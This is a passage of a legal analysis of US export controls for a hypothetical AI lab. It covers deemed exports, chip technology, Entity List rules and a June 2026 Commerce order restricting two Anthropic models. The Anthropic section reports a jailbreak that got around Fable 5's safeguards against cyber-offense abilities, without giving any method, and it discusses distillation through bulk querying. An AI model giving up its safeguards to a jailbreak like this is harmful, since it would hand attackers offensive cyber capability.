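BIS also included a grandfather clause for people whom an affected organization already employed on 6 September 2024, whether or not they are permanent staff. They can continue to receive the technology, including later versions of it, without a license unless they are on a US restricted-party list such as the Entity List. For example, a Chinese engineer who joined a quantum laboratory in August 2024 needs no license under these controls, but a Chinese colleague who joined that October does.

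Gate-all-around technology is an exception to the clause. For Chinese nationals, the regulation refers to a separate general license, a standing permission from BIS for anyone who meets its terms. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* explains that users must report every year, and that BIS wrote the exclusions to avoid disrupting ongoing research. For quantum technology, BIS asked for comments on whether deemed exports should have a different licensing policy.

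These controls are unlikely to affect the chips in our example, because Nvidia's H100 uses an older type of transistor. The newest manufacturing processes use gate-all-around transistors, so the controls may matter when the institute replaces its hardware. A chip maker's notes on a future product could mix information that the Chinese researcher is allowed to see with information that she is not.

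High-performance computers had their own list entries long before the 2022 chip controls, with a separate measure of computing power called Adjusted Peak Performance. Some machines now meet both the old and the new thresholds, and BIS puts these in paragraphs ending in ".z". BIS explained in its 2023 answers that such an item keeps its original license requirements and gains the newer regional-stability ones. For deemed exports, the exemption removes only the newer requirements. If the original control is for national security, a Chinese citizen may still need a license for information on how to develop or build the machine, and a German citizen may need a license or an exception.

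In 2016, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* relaxed the older controls by dropping a special review of foreign nationals for deemed exports under two license exceptions, one of them for computers. A lab that designs its own supercomputer should therefore check the exceptions before it applies for a license. A lab that only installs and runs purchased servers will rarely need the controlled information.

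When the institute asks the chip maker for a document's ECCN, it should also ask for every reason for control that applies. ECCN 3E001 covers technology for many different products, so you can't tell from "3E001" alone whether the Chinese researcher may read the document.

### Visa petitions and license applications

US employers often have to answer the deemed-export question before a new colleague arrives. To sponsor a temporary worker, an employer usually files Form I-129 with the immigration service, and for some visas the form includes a certification about export controls. These visas include the H-1B for specialized jobs, the L-1 for transfers within a company and the O-1A for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science.

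The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the arms-export rules. It also certifies either that it needs no license to release its technology to this person, or that it needs one and will keep the person away from the controlled technology until it has the license. It signs the form under penalty of perjury. The immigration service's approval is not an export license, and BIS can still pursue a violation if the employer's answer was wrong.

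For the Chinese citizen on an H-1B, the institute could certify that no license is needed if it has confirmed the exemption and her job involves no other restricted technology. It should record how it reached that answer. The certification reflects the job as the institute understood it at the time, so the institute has to check again if she later moves to a project on newer chips.

The form's question never comes up for some staff. The Indian permanent resident needs no work visa. The Canadian researcher may be able to come on a TN visa, a category for Canadian and Mexican professionals that the certification does not cover. A foreign student who works at the institute after graduating may need no employer petition at first. The deemed-export rule still applies to the Canadian and the student, so an institute that relies on its immigration lawyers to raise the issue will miss them.

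If someone needs a license, the employer normally applies. It describes the technology, the person's background and job, and how it will limit their access to what the license allows. A narrow request helps because "all chip technology" is much harder to assess than three named manuals. Deemed exports are a small part of BIS's licensing work, so the average waiting time for all licenses is a poor guide to how long a deemed-export license will take. In the meantime, the employer should find other work for the person and block their access to the restricted files.

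### The four researchers at the US site

Under the general rules, none of the sixteen pairs of person and task needs a deemed-export license, assuming the exemption remained in effect after November. The chip restrictions have led many people to expect a much stricter answer, at least for the Chinese citizen.

The table assumes that the chip documents are 3E001 technology for an H100-class chip, controlled only for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons. It also assumes that nobody is on a restricted-party list or plans a prohibited use. It treats closed weights as EAR99 technology, which is the cautious reading. It does not cover government orders aimed at particular models, or limits in the institute's contracts with the model developer and the chip maker.

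| Researcher | Querying a closed model | Studying its raw weights | Studying open weights | Using chip design information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German citizen | No license: no release | No license: EAR99 | Outside the EAR | No license: Germany is not a restricted country here |
| Chinese citizen | No license: no release | No license: EAR99 | Outside the EAR | No license if the deemed-export exemption still stands |
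| Canadian citizen born in Iran | No license: no release | No license: EAR99 | Outside the EAR | No license: Canada counts, and Iran does not |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence | No license: not a foreign person | No license: not a foreign person | Outside the EAR | No license: not a foreign person |

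## When a government order restricts one model

Under the general rules, all four researchers at the US site can query a closed US model and study its raw weights without a license. The government can quickly change that for individual models, as it did on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two new models from Anthropic.

### Is-informed letters

Commerce used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for specified items or recipients. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first, and it does not normally make the letter public.

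Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually name particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and a public rule often follows. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia received a letter requiring licenses to send its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published its first controls on advanced chips.

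A letter works quickly and gives buyers no time to stockpile. But other companies can't read it, so they have to guess whether their own products raise the same concern.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for governments and selected companies. Fable 5, the public version, ran on Mythos 5 with added safeguards intended to keep users from accessing that ability.

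Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the company needed a license to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

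The license requirement applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice. By midnight it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. Its less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

In principle Anthropic could have applied for licenses. But licensing named parties suits a chip maker with a few dozen customers much better than a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users.

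### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found one in Fable 5 that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy passed the finding to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

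*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side, as given publicly by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

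Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor flaws. It believed that users could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

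The government has not published a technical evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the jailbreak. Even a narrow jailbreak could worry officials, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and someone might find a broader one later. But if GPT-5.5 offered the same help, restricting Anthropic alone protected very little. A ban on foreigners is also poorly suited to stopping misuse of a jailbreak, since American criminals can use one too.

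Some observers suspected a political motive for the export controls. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls when they came. Other observers thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

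### How Commerce eased the controls

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that suitable safeguards were in place, so Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, to the organizations listed in an annex, or to those organizations' foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

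Mythos 5, which had the stronger cyber abilities, came back before Fable 5. This makes some sense, because Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a short list of known organizations, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone. It is still unclear what Anthropic did about the jailbreak to satisfy the government.

Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). It did so after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The general rules have applied to both models since then.

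### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The provision lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of such a control, so the form of the letter fits the Act. A model that is very good at finding security flaws is plausibly an emerging technology.

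Commerce's procedure is harder to defend. The Act provides for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify the technologies that need control. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic letter and that the law required none. He said BIS doesn't necessarily put is-informed letters through the process it uses for licenses (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could use the section on emerging technology without following that section's own process. The government might answer that interim controls exist for cases that can't wait.

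The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. An item doesn't need its own entry on the Commerce Control List, so this provision could reach a model that is otherwise EAR99. (The list did still have an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, but Commerce had promised not to enforce it.)

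Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported cyber abilities give some factual support for a finding of risk. But section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick's letter covered people outside them, such as a nurse in Norway. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agency might use a Norwegian account, but the agency could use an American account just as easily, and the letter left US citizens free to use both models.

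Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology", because Lutnick did not identify any item whose development, production or use would require the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have defended itself by invoking the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was already widely available. This argument seems weak to us because the exclusion covers software that the public can obtain, and the millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not download it.

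### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter applies to someone who just queries Fable 5 through an interface only if the exchange of questions and answers counts as an export or a release of the model.

BIS's position that remote use of hosted software is not an export comes from advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. An advisory opinion answers one company's question about its own facts, so BIS can take a different view of AI models. But Commerce didn't announce a change of policy or explain why a chatbot differs from other hosted software.

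The letter's wording was also unclear. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called it so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. On his reading, Anthropic could have kept serving the public and only blocked its foreign staff from accessing the weights. Anthropic understandably did not test this reading on a Friday night, since it faced criminal penalties. Commerce seems to have meant the broader reading, since Lutnick wrote on 26 June that trusted partners could now "access" Mythos 5.

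The government has two main arguments for treating access as an export. The first is that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs do this with its models. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's ability, selling answers to a rival lab is a bit like handing over the model.

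The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering compiled software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. BIS also said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than rebuilding source code. Even so, the risk comes from customers who send questions in bulk. It would justify limiting those customers, but hardly barring foreign visitors from asking everyday questions.

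The other argument, which Rozenshtein points out, is that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This argument doesn't depend on whether the user receives the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. We find it the more convincing of the two, and it matches the government's stated worry. But it supports a control only on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

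Under the rules as they stood in June, Commerce could probably restrict a lab from giving foreign employees the raw weights, but probably could not restrict ordinary use through an interface. No court has decided either question.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to give BIS clearer power over remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate foreign persons' use, over the internet or a cloud service, of items subject to the EAR, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The version the House passed adds "remote access" to the 2018 Act's list of what Commerce may control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

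The bill has wide support. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats backing the Senate version. But PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still showed the bill in the Senate Banking Committee in late June, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

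Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to act. The government can reply that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and that a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The second point is fair, but the bill and the advisory opinions together make it harder to claim that BIS had the power all along.

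If the bill passed, Commerce would have authority over access, but for the June letter it would still need a reason to apply a provision about a few countries' intelligence services to the whole world.

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 avoids the gap for advanced chips by controlling the chips themselves, so BIS does not have to call the remote use an export. The rule does not cover access to models.

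### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its central claim was that Commerce had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

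The claim about statutory power mattered because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company that challenges a license requirement only as unreasonable will probably fail. It has a better chance if it can show that Commerce had no power to impose the requirement.

The case ended before a judge could decide this. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion. This could easily happen again. If Commerce withdraws each order within a few weeks, customers will have lost work but will have little left to ask a court for.

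### What followed

In an executive order of 2 June, the White House had already directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

After the Anthropic letter, developers had a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily. On 26 June a second developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first, and that it had told the government who they were. It called the limited release a short-term step. Mayer Brown's account of the announcement does not name the developer, but the company was probably OpenAI, which according to Axios had complained that government reviews of its model were not sustainable.

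At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. Mentioning a penalty for staying out makes the framework less voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that apply equally to everyone.

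In an October interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He recalled that Anthropic became subject to them within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

The June executive order also set an August deadline for a formal process to assess models' cyber abilities. Even if agencies use such a process, developers cannot tell from it when a poor result will lead to an is-informed letter. BIS does not appear to have published criteria for sending or lifting these letters. An institute that depends on a US model should assume that another restriction could come with a few hours' notice or none.

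### Category 0Y521

Mayer Brown suggests the EAR's temporary 0Y521 category as a more orderly way to impose such a restriction in future. The category is for items that no existing list entry covers but that BIS thinks it should control quickly. The Y is replaced by a letter for the kind of item, so software is 0D521 and technology is 0E521. BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item. The temporary entry normally lasts a year, though BIS can extend it, and BIS can write a permanent entry in that time.

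BIS has already applied the category to AI. In January 2020, it used 0D521 to control certain software for training neural networks to analyze satellite images, and required a license to export that software anywhere except Canada.

Unlike a letter to Anthropic, a 0Y521 entry would be public and would cover every developer whose model met its description, so companies could check their models before release. But BIS would find that description hard to write. It could set a threshold for training computation, which would be simple to apply but a poor guide to whether a model can attack a network. It could instead base the threshold on tests of hacking ability, which would be closer to the concern, but the result may depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try.

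BIS would also have to decide whether a model is software (product group D) or technology (product group E). A new entry would not resolve the question of remote access.

### The example lab on 12 June

Suppose our institute was using both Anthropic models that day, and that Anthropic had also let it study the raw weights of Mythos 5.

It is 2:21 pm at the California site when Anthropic receives the letter. Nobody at the institute knows about it, so the German, Chinese and Canadian researchers keep sending queries. If access is an export, Anthropic may be making an unlicensed export with each answer. The institute itself probably faces little legal risk from queries its staff sent before they could have heard of the letter.

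By 9 pm both models are off. The Indian permanent resident loses access along with her colleagues, although the letter did not apply to her. Scheduled jobs fail overnight. The institute's engineers then have to find every program that calls either model. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that these can include internal tools and autonomous agents as well as the chat window. Some programs may have switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, which keeps the work going but could spoil an experiment whose earlier results came from Mythos 5.

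Whether the researchers can keep using the raw weights depends on where the weights are stored. Anthropic can cut off access to weights on its own servers, but if the institute has its own copy, that copy will keep running on the institute's cluster after the shutdown. The license requirement was addressed to Anthropic, and it is doubtful whether it binds another holder of the same file. We would still block the three foreign persons from the file that evening, because the EAR forbids dealing with an item when you know that a violation is about to occur, and BIS could send the institute a separate letter the next morning. The permanent resident could keep working.

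Openly published weights and the chip maker's documents are unaffected, because the letter named only two models.

The same letter reaches foreign sites outside working hours, at 10:21 pm on Friday in London and 5:21 am on Saturday in Singapore. Staff in London wake up to find both models unavailable, while a researcher in Singapore might lose access in the middle of Saturday morning. Nationality helps less at these sites because the letter covered any export of the models from the United States. On the government's reading, Anthropic would need a license to serve even the permanent resident if she were in London. If the London office held a copy of the weights, the letter's terms also covered passing it to another organization in Britain or sending it to Germany, though again it is doubtful whether they bound anyone except Anthropic.

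The table follows access to Mythos 5 through an interface.

| Period | German, Chinese and Canadian researchers in California | Indian permanent resident in California | All four at a foreign site |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 June, on the government's reading | License needed | No license needed | License needed |
| 12 to 26 June, in practice | No access | No access | No access |
| 26 to 30 June, if the institute was on Commerce's list | Access | Access | Access, if the list included the office's legal entity |
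| 26 to 30 June, if it was not | No access | No access | No access |
| After Commerce ended the controls | General rules | General rules | General rules |

The late June exemption did not distinguish between nationalities. At a listed organization, a Chinese employee could use Mythos 5 on the same terms as a German one, but a visiting student who was not an employee might not qualify. Our institute would probably not have been listed, because Anthropic described the approved organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

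### Government testers abroad

Some governments, including Britain through its AI Security Institute, test leading models themselves. The EAR counts foreign governments and their agencies as foreign persons, so the 12 June letter applied to these testers as well as to customers. Axios reports that losing the two models hurt the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory.

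There seems to be no public account of what happened to any particular testing team. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone and then restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations, so foreign testers probably had no access through the ordinary service until the controls ended on 30 June. A team with its own copy of a model could have continued, though it is unclear whom the letter bound. The gap came at a bad time for the other teams, because they could have given an independent opinion on how serious the jailbreak was.

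## How US rules follow technology to a site abroad

If the institute moved from California to London, much of what it holds would stay subject to the EAR. Under BIS's *Part 734*, an item outside the United States is subject to the EAR if it meets any one of three main tests: it is of US origin, it contains more than a minimum share of controlled US content, or it is the direct product of certain US technology or software.

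### US origin

US-origin items stay subject to the EAR no matter how many times they are transferred. Suppose a US developer gives its closed weights to the institute's London office, and the institute treats them as technology. Sending the weights to Paris would be a reexport, and giving them to another organization in Britain would be an in-country transfer.

The rules are less clear if the London researchers train those weights further, because the EAR has no test for when a modified model stops being US-origin. The list entry that BIS withdrew in November covered models that had been further trained abroad, so a careful institute would treat its modified version as US-origin too.

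Sending or storing unclassified technology or software, including between a lab's own sites, is not an export or reexport if the sender encrypts it end to end to the required standard, gives no third party the key, and does not deliberately store it in a Group D:5 country. This exclusion does not cover the release that happens when someone in London reads the decrypted file.

### US content

A foreign-made product that contains US parts or code is subject to the EAR if the controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Content is "controlled" only if it would need a license to be exported to the destination by itself, so whether a product is subject to the EAR can depend on where it is being sent.

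Suppose the London team writes a $1 million program for testing chip designs and includes some US source code that would need a license for the buyer's country. If that code is worth $200,000, the share is 20 percent and the program passes this test. If it is worth $300,000, the share is 30 percent and the whole program is subject to the EAR. For software, the total value includes estimated future sales, so a higher forecast lowers the share. The institute must keep a record of how it calculated the share.

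Before relying on the 10 or 25 percent limit for technology in documents, the institute must also send BIS a one-time report and wait 30 days. If BIS raises questions in that time, the institute must wait until BIS accepts the calculation.

For some items, the EAR sets no minimum share of US content. Foreign encryption technology, for example, is subject to the EAR if it incorporates any controlled US encryption technology. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 control on data centers also has no minimum, so putting a US chip into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control.

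### Direct products

US source code that a foreign team uses only as a tool does not count as content. The direct-product rules are about such tools.

Nvidia has its H100 chips made in Taiwan. Under the rule for advanced chips, a foreign-made chip in 3A090, such as the H100, is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is a product of such technology or software. Few advanced chip plants could avoid both conditions. If a French company designs a chip of this class in Paris and has it made in Taiwan, the chip is probably subject to the EAR before it reaches London. The rule applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November.

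The rule also covers the technology for these chips. The French company's own design documents can therefore fall under the EAR if its engineers produced them with listed US software. If a Chinese engineer then reads them in Paris, US law may apply even though no American was involved with the chip. A buyer can ask its supplier to certify whether an item is subject to these rules. BIS provides a model certificate for this but still expects the buyer to make its own checks.

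Model weights used to have their own direct-product rule, which depended on list entry 4E091. That entry is gone, so the rule no longer covers anything. If the institute trains a model from scratch in Paris on US chips, the weights are probably outside the EAR.

We would be less confident in one case, where a data center's operator sends new weights to Huawei. The direct-product rules for Huawei and certain other companies on the Entity List cover foreign-made items of any kind, even unlisted ones. In the old rule on weights, BIS treated the chips that trained a model as a plant or part of one, and it could try the same argument for the data center. The argument is a stretch, but Bosch's fine shows how expensive these rules can be for a European company.

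### When showing a document abroad is a reexport

In London, the deemed-reexport rule in section 734.14 covers releases to the German, Chinese and Canadian researchers, who are all third-country nationals there. It doesn't cover the Indian citizen while she keeps her US permanent residence, though she could lose that by staying abroad too long.

The test of nationality at a site abroad is the same as in California, and travel doesn't change the outcome. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain. A release of technology to him counts as a release to Britain, even while he is visiting Germany.

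Of the four tasks, normally only the one that uses chip documents could need a license. The exemption for advanced-chip technology also covers deemed reexports, if it is still in effect after the November rule.

If the exemption no longer applies, or the document falls under another control, the institute can turn to section 734.20, which contains three safe harbors (releases that BIS does not treat as deemed reexports). Each applies only if the institute may receive the technology at that site, either under a license, under an exception or because it needs neither.

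The broadest safe harbor covers anyone whose most recent citizenship or permanent residence is in a country to which the technology could be exported from the United States without a license or under a license exception. It applies to visitors as well as employees.

Another safe harbor covers permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners. The release must take place in an A:5 country or the United States. If our Canadian researcher still holds Iranian citizenship, she doesn't qualify, although she can usually rely on the broader safe harbor because her latest citizenship is Canadian.

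For permanent and regular employees of other nationalities, the release must take place in the United States or in a country where the employer is located or operates. A Chinese researcher from the London office couldn't rely on this provision at a conference in Tokyo if the employer does no business in Japan. The employer must also have effective procedures against diversion and meet one of six further conditions. One is that the employee holds a security clearance from the host government. Four are for British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch organizations that already run certain arrangements under the US arms-export rules. An AI lab without defense work would probably use the remaining option, which is to do its own screening of the employee.

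### Who counts as an employee, and how to screen them

A permanent and regular employee is someone the institute employs for at least a year. A contractor can also qualify if they have a long-term relationship with the institute, work full time and only for the institute under its direction, and sign a nondisclosure certification. A staffing agency that supplies the contractor can have no other role in the work.

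A summer intern does not qualify, nor does a contractor who spends two days a week at a university. A new hire with a permanent contract probably qualifies from the first day, since the definition seems to concern how long the job is meant to last rather than how long the person has held it.

To use the screening option, the employer must:

- have the employee sign a nondisclosure agreement that rules out passing on controlled technology contrary to the EAR;
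- check whether the employee has "substantive contacts" with countries in Group D:5;
- maintain a technology security plan that includes the screening procedures;
- keep the screening records for five years or as long as the person works there, whichever is longer;
- give the plan and records to BIS for law enforcement on request.

If the check finds substantive contacts, BIS presumes a risk of diversion unless it decides otherwise. Such contacts include regularly traveling to a D:5 country, having a home or business relationships there, and receiving a salary from there.

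Considering a person's ties is fairer than testing nationality alone, because a Chinese citizen who left long ago may have fewer ties to China than a British colleague with a business in Shanghai. But the definition also includes recent or continuing contact with nationals of D:5 countries. Taken literally, that covers an employee's weekly phone call to her parents in Chengdu. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to exclude everyone with family in China, since the safe harbor would then help very few of the Chinese employees who need it, but the regulation does not distinguish ordinary family contact from contact that poses a real risk. An employer should record what the contacts are and ask BIS about doubtful cases before it releases anything.

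### London, Paris and Singapore

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* places the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada in A:5. Singapore is in A:6, a group of friendly countries that get narrower benefits. The A:5 safe harbor therefore does not cover a release in Singapore, even to a German employee.

Membership of A:5 can change. In 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into the group, although Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that the country belongs to none of the four traditional international export control regimes. An institute that keeps its own copy of the list should check that it is current before each important decision.

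For chip documents, the license requirement in the November rule matters more than Singapore's place in Country Group A:6. Our institute can't use the exclusion for US companies, so it needs a license or an exception before anyone in Singapore, including Singaporeans, opens one of these documents.

The table assumes permanent employees and the same H100-class design document as in California.

| Site | Can the institute receive the document? | Chinese citizen | Canadian citizen born in Iran |
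|---|---|---|---|
| London | Yes, without a license | No license if the chip exemption still stands; otherwise the institute can try screening | No license: Canada counts |
| Paris | Yes, without a license | Same as London | No license: Canada counts |
| Singapore | Only with a license or exception | Once the institute has permission, same as London, unless a license condition excludes her | Once the institute has permission, no separate license, unless a condition excludes her |

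The special arrangements under the arms-export rules cover British organizations but not French ones, so the London office has one more option than the Paris office. An office in Amsterdam would have a similar option.

The result is less favorable for the Canadian's hypothetical brother, because the anti-terrorism controls still apply to him. The screening safe harbor does not exclude Iranians, so in principle he could qualify in London after a check of his contacts with Iran. But the United States has separate embargo rules for Iran, so the institute should get legal advice before relying on the safe harbor.

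### A visitor on a listed university's payroll

Suppose a professor spends a sabbatical at the London office while a Chinese university on the Entity List still pays her salary. BIS addressed a similar case in its old answers on deemed exports. A company wanted to discuss technology with a visitor on sabbatical from a listed Indian organization. The technology would not normally need a license for India, but BIS said the company needed one because a release to the visitor was a release to the employer.

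BIS gave a different answer about an Indian citizen who had previously worked for a listed organization for three years. The new employer needed a license only for technology that would need one for export to India. So the institute should ask about current jobs, including any from which the visitor is on leave. Unpaid leave probably makes no difference, since BIS's earlier answer relied on the visitor still being an employee.

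BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, are less definite, saying that releasing technology or source code in the United States to an employee or representative of a listed organization "may require" a license. The wording may be cautious partly because some listings cover every item subject to the EAR, while others cover only certain items. Both sets of answers concern releases in the United States, but Entity List restrictions also apply to reexports and in-country transfers, so the institute should expect the same approach in London.

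The professor may therefore need a license to study closed weights that a Chinese colleague on the permanent staff can study without one. If her university's listing covers all items, she needs a license even for EAR99 weights. License exceptions are rarely available, and BIS usually applies a presumption of denial. A French professor on the same payroll would have the same problem, so her nationality makes no difference.

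She can still query a closed model under the general rules and work with published weights. The institute could host her on a project that uses only open materials and leaves everyone free to publish the results. BIS treats any dealing with a listed organization as a warning sign, so the institute should record who pays her and keep her account separate from controlled files.

### Companies that listed organizations own

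At present, an Entity List restriction covers a listed organization's branches and divisions, which are legally part of it, but does not automatically extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary. A professor from the listed university's computing department is therefore covered, while an engineer from a company spun off from the university may not be. The institute should still check that the company won't pass the technology to the university, because helping a front company get around the restriction is itself a violation.

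The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 changed this for companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organizations. The listed owners' shares count together, so a startup owned 30 percent by one listed organization and 25 percent by another would be covered.

The rule lasted only a few weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS estimated that the suspension would mean 245 fewer license applications over that year (Federal Register, 2025). That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because some exporters would drop a deal rather than apply.

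The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) links the extension to the trade truce. China made a similar move on 9 November, when its commerce ministry put off its own controls against 16 US organizations for another two months, as Xinhua reports in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that the rule's return depends at least as much on the trade talks as on its merits.

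Unless BIS acts again, a visitor from an affected startup who needs no license in December could need one by mid-January. The institute should find out who owns the startup before the visit. It should also read the notes at the end of the regulations, because the August 2026 text still included some suspended wording as though it applied.

Ownership below 50 percent can matter too. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as a warning sign that calls for more checks. The same article quotes BIS as saying that, before the Affiliates Rule, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was generally outside the restrictions. This earlier position is hard to reconcile with BIS's current answer that branches are always part of the listed organization. We would follow the current answer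 because it is stricter.

### US citizens who work abroad

Some US rules apply to a person's work even when no item is subject to the EAR. They cover "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world, including citizens and permanent residents. In London, they cover the Indian citizen with US permanent residence but not the Chinese citizen, who was a U.S. person in California only because she was physically in the US.

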